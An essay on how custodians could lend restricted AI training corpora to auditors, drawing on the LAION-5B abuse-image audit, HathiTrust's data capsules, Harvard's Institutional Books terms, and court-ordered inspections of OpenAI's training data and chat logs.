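No contract or loan period can make it lawful to hold images of child sexual abuse. The best-known case involves LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images that a German nonprofit released in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory audited it in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

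Thiel could not download the images and view them, because US law has no general exemption that lets researchers possess such material. He started with the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be unsafe. He then relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images. He also searched for entries that resembled the matches. The researchers did not view the abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

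The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside checks had confirmed 1,008. If the 3,226 were the only ones, they would make up about 1 entry in 1.8 million, and an auditor would have to sample about 5.4 million entries at random for a 95% chance of including at least one. The true number may be higher, because fingerprints match only images that someone has already identified, and many of the links were dead by 2023. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a version with 2,236 links removed.

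The audit was possible without a loan because LAION-5B was public and contained links and safety scores, not the pictures. A closed corpus would contain the files, and lending it could expose both custodian and borrower to prosecution. A custodian should therefore arrange fingerprint matching with a child protection organization before it accepts a corpus, and again before a loan, because the lists of known images keep growing. The auditor could review the procedure and the number of matches without seeing the pictures.

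Legislators have begun to provide for authorized testing of models, but not of corpora. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child protection organizations to test whether a model can generate abuse images. Without authorization, a tester who produced an image could commit a crime. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate this material, which took effect on December 2, 2026, makes an exception only where national law already provides a defense. A tester in the EU would therefore have to check the law of each country involved. An auditor who wanted to inspect a corpus could not assume that permission to test a model also covered possession of the training images.

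## Letting researchers compute on texts they cannot take away

The fair use rulings and the US text-mining exemption both favor borrowers who run programs on a custodian's computers and leave with results instead of texts. The HathiTrust Research Center, at Indiana University and the University of Illinois, ran a large service of this kind from 2011 until September 30, 2026. It started with books that were out of copyright, and in September 2018 it opened the whole collection, then 16.7 million items, to computational research (HathiTrust, 2018). The center wrote its rules for scholars studying library books, but they are still a useful model for lending an AI corpus without handing it over.

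### From application to download

HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Policies* and HathiTrust Research Center's *Data Capsule Terms of Use* set out most of the procedure. A typical project on in-copyright books had seven steps:

1. The researcher opened an account with an email address from a university or nonprofit research organization. The center rejected Gmail addresses and admitted people from for-profit organizations only in certain cases.
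2. The researcher accepted the terms of use and filled in a form describing the planned analysis and the expected outputs. Only people at HathiTrust member institutions could ask for in-copyright books. Staff checked that they had a legitimate research purpose and understood the rules.
3. The center created a data capsule, a virtual computer that ran on the center's machines and looked like an ordinary desktop. At this stage the researcher could use the internet to install software, but could not open the library's texts.
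4. The researcher switched the capsule to a secure mode, which made the texts available and cut off general internet access.
5. The researcher analyzed the texts with the center's tools or their own programs, alone or with up to five collaborators. The center could review information about what they did.
6. To take anything out, the researcher submitted it for release. Staff or software checked the files, and the center could refuse some or all of them.
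7. The researcher had 14 days to download approved results. The center deleted the capsule 18 months after the researcher last logged in.

These rules did not limit how many people could analyze the same book at once, but computers were scarce. When the center could not meet demand, it gave members priority and could recall a capsule so that more people could use the service.

Cutting off the internet stops a program from sending out a book, but a person can still photograph the screen. To prevent that, the center had to rely on the terms of use and its power to review activity.

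### The line between computing and reading

HathiTrust Research Center's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* (2017) defines non-consumptive research as computational analysis of one or more volumes. The definition excludes research in which someone reads or displays "substantial portions" of a restricted volume to understand its expressive content. A portion is substantial if it is "sufficient in quality or quantity to provide a substitute" for access to that content. A passage that reveals only facts about the book or the world does not count as a substantial portion.

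The center set no limit in words or pages, so reviewers could treat a cookbook differently from a novel, and could refuse even a short extract if it contained most of what a reader would want. But researchers could not be sure in advance whether a borderline file would pass. If they disagreed with the reviewers, the center had the final say.

Researchers could look at passages inside the capsule to verify results, improve their programs or choose short quotations. An AI auditor would also need to look at passages to identify false alerts.

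The policy gives examples of files that could leave the capsule:

- counts of how often each word appears;
- topic models, which are groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "strata", "beds" and "rocks";
- names of people and places;
- short phrases, such as "lonely lighthouse";
- a search term with a few words on either side;
- statistical summaries, such as a table of a program's guesses at who wrote each book, in which it took a Dickens volume for one by Austen.

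Such files had to pass two tests: statistics could not be easy to turn back into a substantial portion of any book, and excerpts could not add up to such a portion. Both tests are harder to apply than the examples suggest. A list of every ten-word sequence in a novel looks like a table of phrases, but software could chain most of the sequences back together because each shares nine words with the next. A researcher could also request a few different paragraphs every week, and a reviewer would notice only with a record of everything the researcher and any collaborators had already exported from the same book.

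### What an AI project could have exported

The policy is older than today's language models, so applying it to AI work takes some inference. It would clearly allow token counts. An auditor could use them to measure the size of a corpus, the share of each language or how often a drug's name appears. The center itself published a dataset of word counts labeled by part of speech.

A contamination report would usually pass output review too. The auditor could export the number of test questions found in the corpus and short extracts around the matches. But if the test is secret, the extracts could reveal its questions to the reviewer, who reads everything exported. Listing the matches by question number would keep the wording out of the report, but the questions would still have to be on the custodian's computer during the search. A Bloom filter that the evaluator queries in private would avoid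 this.

Embeddings are harder to judge. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a passage, and an auditor might use embeddings to find reworded test questions. The numbers fit in a plain text file, so the format is not a problem, but software can sometimes recover much of a short passage from its embedding. A file with one embedding for every sentence of a novel would probably fail the policy's first test, while a single embedding for the whole novel would reveal far less. A reviewer could not tell how much text is recoverable by looking at the numbers, and would have to run a recovery program on a sample.

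A fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that a researcher has trained further on selected texts, would almost certainly fail export review. Exports had to be in "human readable form", such as Unicode or ASCII text, and a model's weights normally come as a binary file. A researcher could print the weights as digits, but for a model with 7 billion weights, at ten characters each, the text would take up about 70 gigabytes, and no one could tell from reading it whether the model had memorized a book. Topic models also come from machine learning, but a reviewer can read their word lists and see that they contain no passages.

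With enough computing power, a researcher could perhaps have trained a model inside the capsule and exported only its test scores. Those scores might satisfy an auditor who wanted to know how a particular set of books changes a model's behavior, but they would be of little use to a developer, who needs the model itself.

### Why HathiTrust stopped paying for the center

In October 2024, HathiTrust told its member libraries that it would stop funding the center at the end of 2026 (HathiTrust, 2024). Mike Furlough, HathiTrust's executive director, wrote that some researchers had used the collection extensively, but many members had "rarely utilized" the center's services and the spending had not benefited all members as intended. He also thought the center had outgrown its funding model, in which researchers led work paid for by HathiTrust, outside funders and in-kind contributions. HathiTrust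 wanted to run large-scale services itself and use new technology to improve the collection for all its users.

None of these reasons involved copyright or a security failure, and Furlough praised the center's methods for analyzing copyrighted books lawfully. The announcement gives no usage figures, so it is hard to tell whether few scholars wanted to compute on the books or many found the service too difficult. It is also weak evidence about demand from AI auditors, because the terms prohibited commercial use, most audit firms could not have opened an account, and the capsules held library books rather than the corpora auditors want to inspect.

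The HathiTrust Research Center has confirmed on its website that its services ended on September 30, 2026 and that user accounts no longer exist. The center will formally close at the end of the year, when HathiTrust will stop sharing data with it, according to the center's *Announcements*. According to its *2026 HTRC Transition Guide*, the University of Illinois will keep running Bookworm, a tool for charting word use over time, and the derived datasets will move to HathiTrust or another host.

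The largest loss is access to in-copyright books. HathiTrust's *HTRC Transition FAQ* describes the capsule as the only way to analyze them computationally, and no replacement appears to be running as of early December 2026.

Books that are out of copyright or openly licensed are easier to get. Under HathiTrust's *Requesting and Using Research Datasets*, researchers can get copies to analyze on their own computers for noncommercial purposes. They must first describe the project, get HathiTrust's approval and sign an agreement. In September 2026, the University of Pennsylvania Libraries announced that a distribution agreement with Google had raised the number of items open to the university's researchers from about 800,000 to 6.6 million.

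### The Public Interest Corpus and its successor

The most likely replacement for the capsule comes from the Public Interest Corpus, whose leaders published their framework in April 2026. They recommend giving academic and nonprofit researchers bulk access through software, and giving students and the public search tools. Cohen, one of the four authors, also wants to serve people who need ten, a hundred or a thousand books for a course or a thesis.

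The framework stays within noncommercial research because fair use is strongest there. Authors Alliance says some cases need extra care, including books that libraries digitized under restrictive contracts, commercial uses of the results, and independent researchers, whose identity and purpose are harder to verify.

The framework grew out of three planning workshops. At the last one, in Oakland, the project team recommended giving academic users the full text of in-copyright books for AI training. According to Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus Update* (2025), other scientists need the same data to reproduce a result, but a researcher who passes on in-copyright text may create legal risk for everyone involved. The loan agreement would have to settle this conflict and cover what happens to a trained model, especially if someone outside academia wants to use it. The capsule rules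 avoided the question about models by not letting model weights leave the capsule.

The Mellon Foundation has since funded the project, awarding HathiTrust $5 million over five years on August 27, 2026, for a program named Transparent Books. According to Authors Alliance (2026), HathiTrust will look after the corpus, Northeastern University's library will develop the search and text-mining tools, and Authors Alliance will lead the policy work. The press release, reprinted in full in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* (Cohen, 2026), includes "the creation of specialized language models" among the intended uses, which goes further than the 2017 policy. The partners have not yet announced whether researchers will receive files or work on HathiTrust's computers, a choice that makes a large legal difference for in-copyright books.

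The service may be harder to sustain than to start. Participants in the Oakland workshop expected it to take four or five years before member libraries supplied most of the money, which is about when the grant will run out. HathiTrust closed the research center partly because many members rarely used what they were paying for, and the new program could have the same problem.

Fees might help fund the new program. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* suggests a price of $0.10 a book, so a corpus of 300,000 books would cost $30,000. The program would need about 33 such orders a year to match its $1 million annual grant. Some well-funded laboratories could pay $30,000, but it would be a lot for a doctoral student.

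### Harvard's terms for Institutional Books

Harvard lets researchers download books and relies on a contract to control what they do next. Starting in 2006, its library let Google scan about a million volumes. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes how a team retrieved the scans, corrected some of the errors in the text and released 983,004 volumes, or 242 billion tokens. The team included Kyle Courtney, who co-wrote the white paper on controlled digital lending. They used HathiTrust's rights database to select books in the public domain, so Harvard did not need to argue fair use or count copies.

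Anyone who wants the text has to give contact details and accept the terms. Under Institutional Data Initiative's *Terms of Use for Early-Access*, named for the Harvard group that runs the project:

- users may not use the books commercially, and anyone affiliated with a company must contact the group first;
- users may not pass on the data, in whole or in part;
- users may publish only transformed outputs that cannot replace the original, such as statistics, charts and evaluations;
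- users must credit Harvard in public-facing work.

The third rule resembles the capsule's export policy, but here the borrower applies it and nobody checks the files. The terms are provisional while Harvard works out a permanent version. At launch, Harvard held back the page images, though it offered to share them freely with researchers and libraries that wanted to review them.

These restrictions are unusual for public-domain books. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) contrasts them with the open release of the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text that EleutherAI made available to anyone in the same month. Harvard's limits are severe by traditional open-access standards. Open Future still defends them because they let Harvard negotiate, whereas without them the largest AI companies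 could take the collection and give nothing back.

Harvard relies on a contract to restrict use of the books because copyright no longer protects them. It would probably struggle to stop someone who got the text from another source and never accepted its terms. The Corpus of Open Greek, a separate dataset on Hugging Face, already contains 527 million words from Institutional Books. Its compilers repeat Harvard's terms and make users agree to them, but Harvard depends on every later recipient to do the same. That risk may be acceptable for nineteenth-century books, but it would not be for medical records or a secret test.

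### Who should hold the data

Four kinds of custodian could hold a restricted corpus. No one seems to have compared them in practice for AI audits, so the ratings here are inferences from the library services and the legal rules.

| Custodian | Independence | Security | Cost | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Weak, since it has a stake in the findings | No extra copy to protect | Low, apart from staff time | Little added risk if the data stays put |
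| A library consortium | Good, unless AI companies fund it | Experienced with books, less so with private data | Moderate where scans already exist | Nonprofits may escape statutory damages |
| An independent audit body | Depends on who pays | It would have to build a secure system | High at first | It would need insurance or a contract that shifts the risk |
| A government agency | Good toward companies, but open to political pressure | Varies by agency | Taxpayers pay | A statute could authorize the copying |

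The custodian's independence matters most when it reviews the results researchers want to export. The HathiTrust Research Center could refuse any export it thought broke the rules, and scholars had reason to accept this because a library gains nothing by suppressing a literary finding. A developer might well gain by suppressing an auditor's finding about its own corpus, and could call an embarrassing number a trade secret. If the developer is the custodian, the loan agreement should list the permitted grounds for refusal and let an outside party decide disputes, as regulators do when platforms object to a researcher's request under the Digital Services Act.

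A library's independence also depends on its funding. Harvard's project receives "unrestricted gifts" from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). These gifts are not a serious conflict of interest for a group that publishes old books, but they would be for one that reviewed audits of those two companies. The Public Interest Corpus planners discussed commercial partnerships as a source of early funding, if partners accept the project's principles.

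Libraries have a large cost advantage with books. Tarkowski and colleagues cite an estimate that Google spent $400 million scanning about 25 million volumes, and a consortium that already holds such scans has to pay only for storage, computers and reviewers. However, it would have to copy and secure a developer's web corpus from scratch. Any custodian can also run out of money, so an agreement for a long audit should require notice similar to the almost two years HathiTrust gave researchers before the capsules closed.

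Liability is what custodians most often try to pass on to users. Harvard's terms cap its liability at whatever the user paid in the previous 12 months, which is nothing for a free download. Users must also cover Harvard's legal costs if they break the terms and someone sues. This promise is worth only as much as the borrower can pay, so it protects a custodian better when the borrower is a large audit firm than when it is a student. A custodian that keeps the texts on its own machines faces less risk from either kind of borrower.

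A consortium is the natural custodian for library books, since it already has the scans and the legal precedents. For a developer's own corpus, it may be better to divide the custodian's job. The developer could keep the files, which avoids a second copy, while an independent body approved the borrowers and reviewed the outputs. The research center divided the work similarly, with HathiTrust supplying the books and two universities running the computers.

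Under this arrangement, a dishonest developer could still remove awkward documents before the auditor arrived. To make that harder, the developer could give the independent body a cryptographic fingerprint of the corpus at the time of training. The auditor would recompute the fingerprint at the start of the session, and the two would not match if any file had changed. The developer would have to commit to the fingerprint before knowing what the auditor was looking for. The auditor would also need some assurance, perhaps from a secure enclave, that the developer had used the fingerprinted files for training.

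## Inspecting a developer's training data under court order

The best-documented cases of outsiders examining a leading developer's training data come from US copyright lawsuits. Before trial, in a stage called discovery, each side can demand evidence from the other, and a judge can compel a party that refuses.

Two groups of plaintiffs used discovery to gain access to OpenAI's training data. Authors including Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates sued in California, and *The New York Times*, the *Daily News* and other publishers sued in New York. Judge Stein now oversees the New York suits, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most disputes about evidence in them. The plaintiffs' lawyers were looking for proof that OpenAI had copied their clients' work, so they were not neutral auditors, but they faced many of the practical problems an auditor would.

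### The room and its rules

In September 2024 the California authors and OpenAI agreed on how the authors' representatives would inspect the data. A magistrate judge adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism called it the first time OpenAI had let an outside party see its training data, and described the main rules:

- The data was on a computer in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, with no connection to the internet or any shared network.
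- Visitors had to show identification, sign a visitor log and sign a non-disclosure agreement.
- They could not bring in any electronic devices.
- They could take notes but could not copy any of the data.

Inspectors could take notes by hand or electronically, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). TechStory reports that they typed electronic notes on a computer in the room and moved them to another device at the end of each day, under the supervision of OpenAI's representatives. The ban on devices kept inspectors from photographing the screen, a safeguard that HathiTrust's data capsule could not provide. But inspectors had to travel to San Francisco, and the company they were investigating supervised the transfer of their notes.

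The publishers agreed to a similar protocol on October 4, 2024. OpenAI could mark the data "attorneys' eyes only", and the label applied until OpenAI withdrew it or the court overruled it. OpenAI supplied the computers, and the publishers paid for their own lawyers and experts.

Other developers have accepted much the same arrangement. Under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) in the *Bartz* case, Anthropic must provide a secure room, an offline computer and a directory describing the data. If Anthropic thinks part of a request is unreasonable, it must object in writing at least three days before the visit. Microsoft agreed to show its data on a secured laptop. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein order re stipulated training data inspection protocol* (2025) reports an inspection order in a record company's suit against Udio, which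 makes an AI music generator.

### Searching hundreds of terabytes

The publishers began their inspection in October 2024, more than nine months after *The Times* sued. By November 1 their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on it, according to a joint letter to the court from the publishers and OpenAI. The publishers had found millions of their works in the corpus but did not know how many more it contained.

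The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, some of which cut off access for hours. They also said OpenAI had shut down searches in progress and refused to install some of the software they needed. OpenAI said the publishers had overloaded the file system with badly formed searches and asked for hundreds of irrelevant programs, including tools for audio and map data and some software that did not exist. It also said that teams from other lawsuits had worked without trouble, and that the disruptions stopped once the publishers managed their use of the machine better.

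These complaints stemmed from a disagreement about who should search the data. The publishers wanted OpenAI to identify which of their works it had used. OpenAI replied that it could not easily find particular articles in several hundred terabytes of unstructured text, and that the rules of discovery let it invite the publishers to search for themselves. The publishers had also asked OpenAI to admit or deny a series of statements about each of nearly 20 million works, which OpenAI counted as almost 500 million requests.

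Much of this is a very large set of membership queries, so an index would have helped. At the speed Xu and colleagues reached, ten computing nodes could index 300 TB in about a month, and later plaintiffs and auditors could use the same index. Inspectors might still need access to the text to look for articles that OpenAI's processing had changed.

### The lost search results

OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines for their searches. On November 14, 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results on one of them, according to a letter from the publishers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but Dataconomy reports that the folder structure and file names were gone, so the publishers could not use the files to show where their articles appeared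 in the corpus. By then, the publishers had spent more than 150 hours on the searches since the start of the month.

OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It says that a change *The Times* requested to the machine's setup wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which OpenAI thinks the newspaper should not have been using to store results. OpenAI maintains that no actual data was lost and that *The Times* only needed to run the searches again.

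On either account, the publishers lost the organization of their results after a change to a machine that OpenAI controlled. Rerunning the searches on a corpus this size could take a long time. The publishers later said they spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf. A custodian could avoid such a loss by backing up an auditor's work every night to encrypted storage that the developer cannot alter, and by getting the auditor's written approval before changing the machine.

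### The order to hand over English Colang

In late January 2025, the California authors won access much closer to a loan of the data. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered OpenAI to give their lawyers all of "English Colang", a dataset it had used to train GPT-4. The authors had argued that the dataset's web pages "very likely" contained their work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Provide Training Dataset to Authors in Suit* (2025).

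OpenAI had already produced two datasets, LibGen 1 and LibGen 2, which the authors said contained pirated copies of their books. It offered only documents of 20,000 words or more from English Colang. The law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) summarizes the arguments. OpenAI said that producing the whole dataset would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. The authors said the partial version would not reveal every infringement, and Illman agreed.

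The 20,000-word minimum would probably have included complete novels, since it equals about 50 pages at 400 words a page. But it would have excluded a short story or a single chapter posted on a website. An auditor should be wary of any similar minimum that a developer proposes, because it can leave out the documents that matter.

To address OpenAI's security concerns, Illman let the company keep the dataset's size and technical details secret, and told the parties to file an updated security plan under seal, so the public cannot read it. Two weeks earlier, he had refused some of the authors' other requests in the Northern District of California's *Order on Discovery Motions* (2025). According to Debevoise, the court in *Kadrey* ordered Meta to produce datasets it had used for fine-tuning but not the original data behind them, which was too large to hand over without undue burden.

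### Paying for queries

The publishers also wanted to query OpenAI's models to see whether they would reproduce articles. OpenAI proposed a limit of $15,000 worth of queries, less than 2% of the $800,000 worth that *The Times* estimated it needed.

A dollar limit is awkward because the developer sets the price of a query, which may be well above the cost of answering it. If the price changes during an audit, so does the number of tests the auditor can run. An audit agreement would do better to specify the number and length of queries, and to allow more if early results show a problem.

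Litigants can withhold their unsuccessful tests. In the California case, OpenAI asked for every prompt the authors' lawyers had tried, including those that did not support their claims. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that the court protected the prompts as part of the lawyers' preparation for trial. This makes sense in a lawsuit, where the other side can run its own tests. But an auditor who reported only the prompts that worked would give a misleading picture of how often a model reproduces text.

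### Twenty million chats

ChatGPT conversation logs show how often the model gives real users text from the publishers' articles, though the logs are not training data. They also contain people's private questions, which made them harder to share than the training corpus in some respects.

In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had chosen to delete (Wang, 2025). The order lasted until the two sides agreed to end it that October. One reason for it was that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation afterward, so a random sample of the surviving chats could understate how often this happened.

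The publishers asked for 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million, saying a smaller sample would be easier to strip of identifying details and still useful for statistics. The publishers accepted. Once OpenAI had finished or nearly finished removing those details, it refused to hand over the full sample and suggested using keyword searches to narrow it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered To Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). It said that 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant and that sharing them would put users' privacy at risk. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext.

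Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million and then refused to reconsider. She thought the removal of identifying details, the court's confidentiality order and the restriction to lawyers' eyes only gave users enough protection. Judge Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026.

If OpenAI's percentage was right, about 2,000 of the chats were relevant. A keyword search might have found many of them, but the publishers would still have needed the full sample to check what it missed and to estimate how common the problem was.

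OpenAI made its first delivery in December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per chat. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, a week before evidence gathering ended. The News Plaintiffs (2026) also say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the chats they had selected, partly because it had deleted the originals. They argue that this left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online.

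In output review, a developer that decides what to redact can leave an auditor with data that is technically complete but of little use. The custodian could first ask for a small trial batch and let the auditor check whether the important fields are still readable. It could also keep a list of the records originally selected to detect any later substitutions.

### What OpenAI could already search

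At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told Wang that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. She then approved the inspection environment, partly because searching seemed just as slow for OpenAI as for the publishers. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs accused OpenAI of misleading the court. They say OpenAI had already searched the training data for their content in an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and that by June 2023 it had built a set of 78 million chats with identifying details removed.

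The publishers ask the court to sanction OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million chats, treating it as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduced their work, and making OpenAI pay some of their costs. In its August response, OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026). OpenAI also said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the publishers' complaints to be about routine practice in a hard-fought case.

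The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026, so the accusations remain one side's account. In March, Wang put off an earlier request for sanctions and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more chats from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

An auditor could face the same uncertainty, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a search is impossible or just inconvenient. Before agreeing to inspect the data by hand, the auditor should ask the developer for a signed list of its existing indexes, search tools and previous searches on the subject. A false answer might still go unnoticed, but the developer could not later excuse it by saying the question was vague.

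### What a voluntary audit could copy

The inspection room, visitor log, ban on devices and Anthropic's directory of the data are easy to copy. The publishers' experience suggests adding a trial run before the inspection, using the auditor's own software and realistically sized searches. The developer and auditor could then fix technical problems without using up the auditor's limited inspection time.

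The court's authority is much harder to replace.

| What the court provides | Possible substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to produce data | A contract the developer signs before the audit | The developer can refuse to sign |
| Testimony under oath | Signed statements from named staff | Usually a lighter penalty for lying |
| Sanctions | A financial penalty, or a public finding that the developer withheld access | The developer has to agree to both in advance |
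| A judge | An independent arbitrator with a short deadline | No power over a developer that walks away |

OpenAI first offered the data for inspection in June 2024, but it produced English Colang and the full set of chats only after judges ordered it to. In a voluntary audit, auditors would probably have received only the narrower versions OpenAI preferred. Access was slow even with a judge involved. The publishers count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences in their disputes with OpenAI over evidence. In an audit before a model's release, an arbitrator would need to decide such disputes within a day or so.

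Regulators can supply some of the missing compulsion. The European Commission, for example, can demand information from makers of general-purpose models. A company might also accept an audit because an important customer or insurer insists on it, in which case the threat of losing business would partly take the place of a sanction.

### Findings that stay sealed

Little of what the lawyers learned is public. The publishers' statement that they found millions of their works is one of the few results available, and it does not specify which articles or how often each one appears. The size of English Colang is secret. *OpenAI, news outlets at loggerheads over ChatGPT sampling in US copyright case* (Whitford, 2025) describes the results of an earlier chat-sampling exercise as largely redacted, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the deposition behind the sanctions motion the same way.

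Lawyers can use sealed evidence from discovery to persuade a judge or negotiate a settlement, but many audits serve their purpose only if customers, regulators and other researchers learn what the auditor found. The loan agreement should therefore list the results the auditor may publish, such as the number of leaked test questions or the estimated share of documents containing personal data. The developer could have a few days to point out trade secrets in the results, but an arbitrator should decide whether to remove them.

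## Setting the number of copies, the length of loans and the queue

The inspection rules in the OpenAI lawsuits controlled who could see the data, where, and with what equipment. CDL adds a limit on how many copies are in use at once. A custodian applying "one copy, one user" to a corpus could count each title separately or treat the whole corpus as one item. The numbers used here to test both versions are illustrative.

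### Lending each title separately

Suppose a researcher needs 10,000 books, the library owns one copy of each, and every book has a 0.1% chance of being out at any given moment. If the loans are independent, the chance that all 10,000 are free at once is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about 0.0045%. On average, ten books would be missing. Someone comparing the vocabulary of novels could manage with the other 9,990, but an auditor looking for leaked test questions could not rule out that they were in one of the ten.

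A second copy of every book would raise the chance to about 99%, but the library would have to buy 10,000 more books. Even that figure is optimistic because loans are not independent. If another researcher borrowed the same list, one copy of every title would be out at once. Real collections can also be much larger. The US District Court for the Northern District of California put Books3 at 196,640 books. At the same loan rate, about 197 of them would be out at any time.

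Software could avoid most of the waiting by borrowing each book only while reading it. At ten seconds a book, one pass over 10,000 books would take about 28 hours, and the program could try again later for any that were on loan. The ratio would then hardly restrict anyone who needed only one pass. It would still obstruct training, which mixes passages from many books and may go through them several times.

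### Lending the corpus as one item

If the custodian lends the whole corpus for 14 days at a time, it can make 26 loans a year. Twenty auditors who need two loans each would require 40. Only 13 of them could have both loans within a year, and serving everyone would take more than 18 months.

Shorter loans help, but the custodian also needs some slack, because requests do not arrive at regular intervals. For requests that arrive at random and loans of fixed length L, the long-run average wait is

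W = ρL / 2(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the year that the corpus is on loan. With 40 requests a year, this gives:

| Loan length | Loans possible in a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | Keeps growing |
| 9 days | 40 | About 320 days |
| 7 days | 52 | About 12 days |
| 2 days | 182 | About 7 hours |

Nine-day loans barely fit into the year. Any idle day puts the schedule behind, and in the long run the average wait approaches a year. Even with seven-day loans, the 12-day wait is longer than the week or so that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

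Some audits would fit into two days. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes a way to measure how much gambling, adult and other unwanted material a corpus contains. A 0.25% sample made the analysis about 148 times faster and cut the time for a 1 TB corpus from months to hours. But a sample that small can miss rare faults. People may also need much longer than their software, as the publishers did when they inspected OpenAI's data.

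A custodian could shorten the queue by having borrowers prepare before their loans start. The HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Specifications and Usage Guide* describes a demo capsule that let researchers practice on out-of-copyright books for 30 days. An auditor could similarly debug a program on public text and join the queue only once the program worked.

When the center recalled capsules at busy times, it chose them partly by date of last use and computing power, and gave researchers five days to respond. Recall would be risky for an audit because deleting the workspace could destroy half-finished results. It would be safer to move audits with a fixed deadline, such as a product launch, ahead of others in the queue.

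### What counts as a copy

Copies are harder to count in AI development than in a library because a developer makes new ones at almost every stage of its work. According to Judge Alsup's order, the main copies at Anthropic were a working copy of each selected book, a cleaned version, a tokenized version of the cleaned text, and further copies of the tokens made repeatedly during training. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* adds that developers need to move a dataset to faster storage before training, and that the computer makes temporary copies of each batch it processes.

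The law does not settle whether all of these count as copies. One appeals court counted software that stayed in a computer's memory long enough for a technician to diagnose a fault. Another did not count fragments of television that stayed in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds. The Copyright Office thinks the answer for AI training depends on the developer's hardware and software, so the same loan might involve a different number of copies, in the legal sense, on different machines.

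Storage raises similar questions. A custodian that spreads a corpus over 100 machines, each holding 1% of the text, could count this as one copy or 100 partial ones. Backups add to the count, though the Second Circuit accepted that HathiTrust needed four copies of its collection.

A single corpus can also contain the same work several times. The Pile includes multiple copies of documents from many of its sources, including Books3, so a single loan of The Pile would include several copies of some books. Separate corpora overlap too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *WirelessMathBench-XL* that the collections of scientific papers in two public datasets, Dolma and ProofPile-2, were repackaged from a third, RedPajama. A custodian that lent all three datasets to different people would have three copies of the same papers on loan.

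The most workable unit is probably a session in which one borrower can access the text. Software can count sessions reliably. But a limit on sessions restricts the number of users rather than copies, and it isn't tied to how many books anyone bought.

### Whether a limit on copies protects anyone

In a library, the owned-to-loaned ratio is supposed to protect sales by preventing what Hansen and Courtney call "getting use of two copies for the price of one". An auditor who only counts leaked test questions isn't using the text as a substitute for buying it, so 20 auditors working at once should reduce the publisher's sales no more than one would. The legal defense based on the ratio also failed in court, so copying the ratio would give a custodian little legal protection.

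A better argument for a cap is that it limits leaks. HathiTrust (2026) announced in March that a pirate website, Anna's Archive, was distributing a large part of its collection and offering a bounty for more. Some of the data had appeared there after an attack on HathiTrust's systems in June 2025. The bounty gives thieves a reason to target borrowers' accounts, and every account is another possible way in.

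The risk of a leak depends mainly on the total number of sessions, not on how many run at once. If each of 40 sessions has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 4%, whether the sessions run one after another or all in the same week. A custodian worried about leaks should therefore limit the number of sessions per year. A cap on simultaneous sessions is more useful when staff watch them live, since two supervisors cannot properly watch ten auditors.

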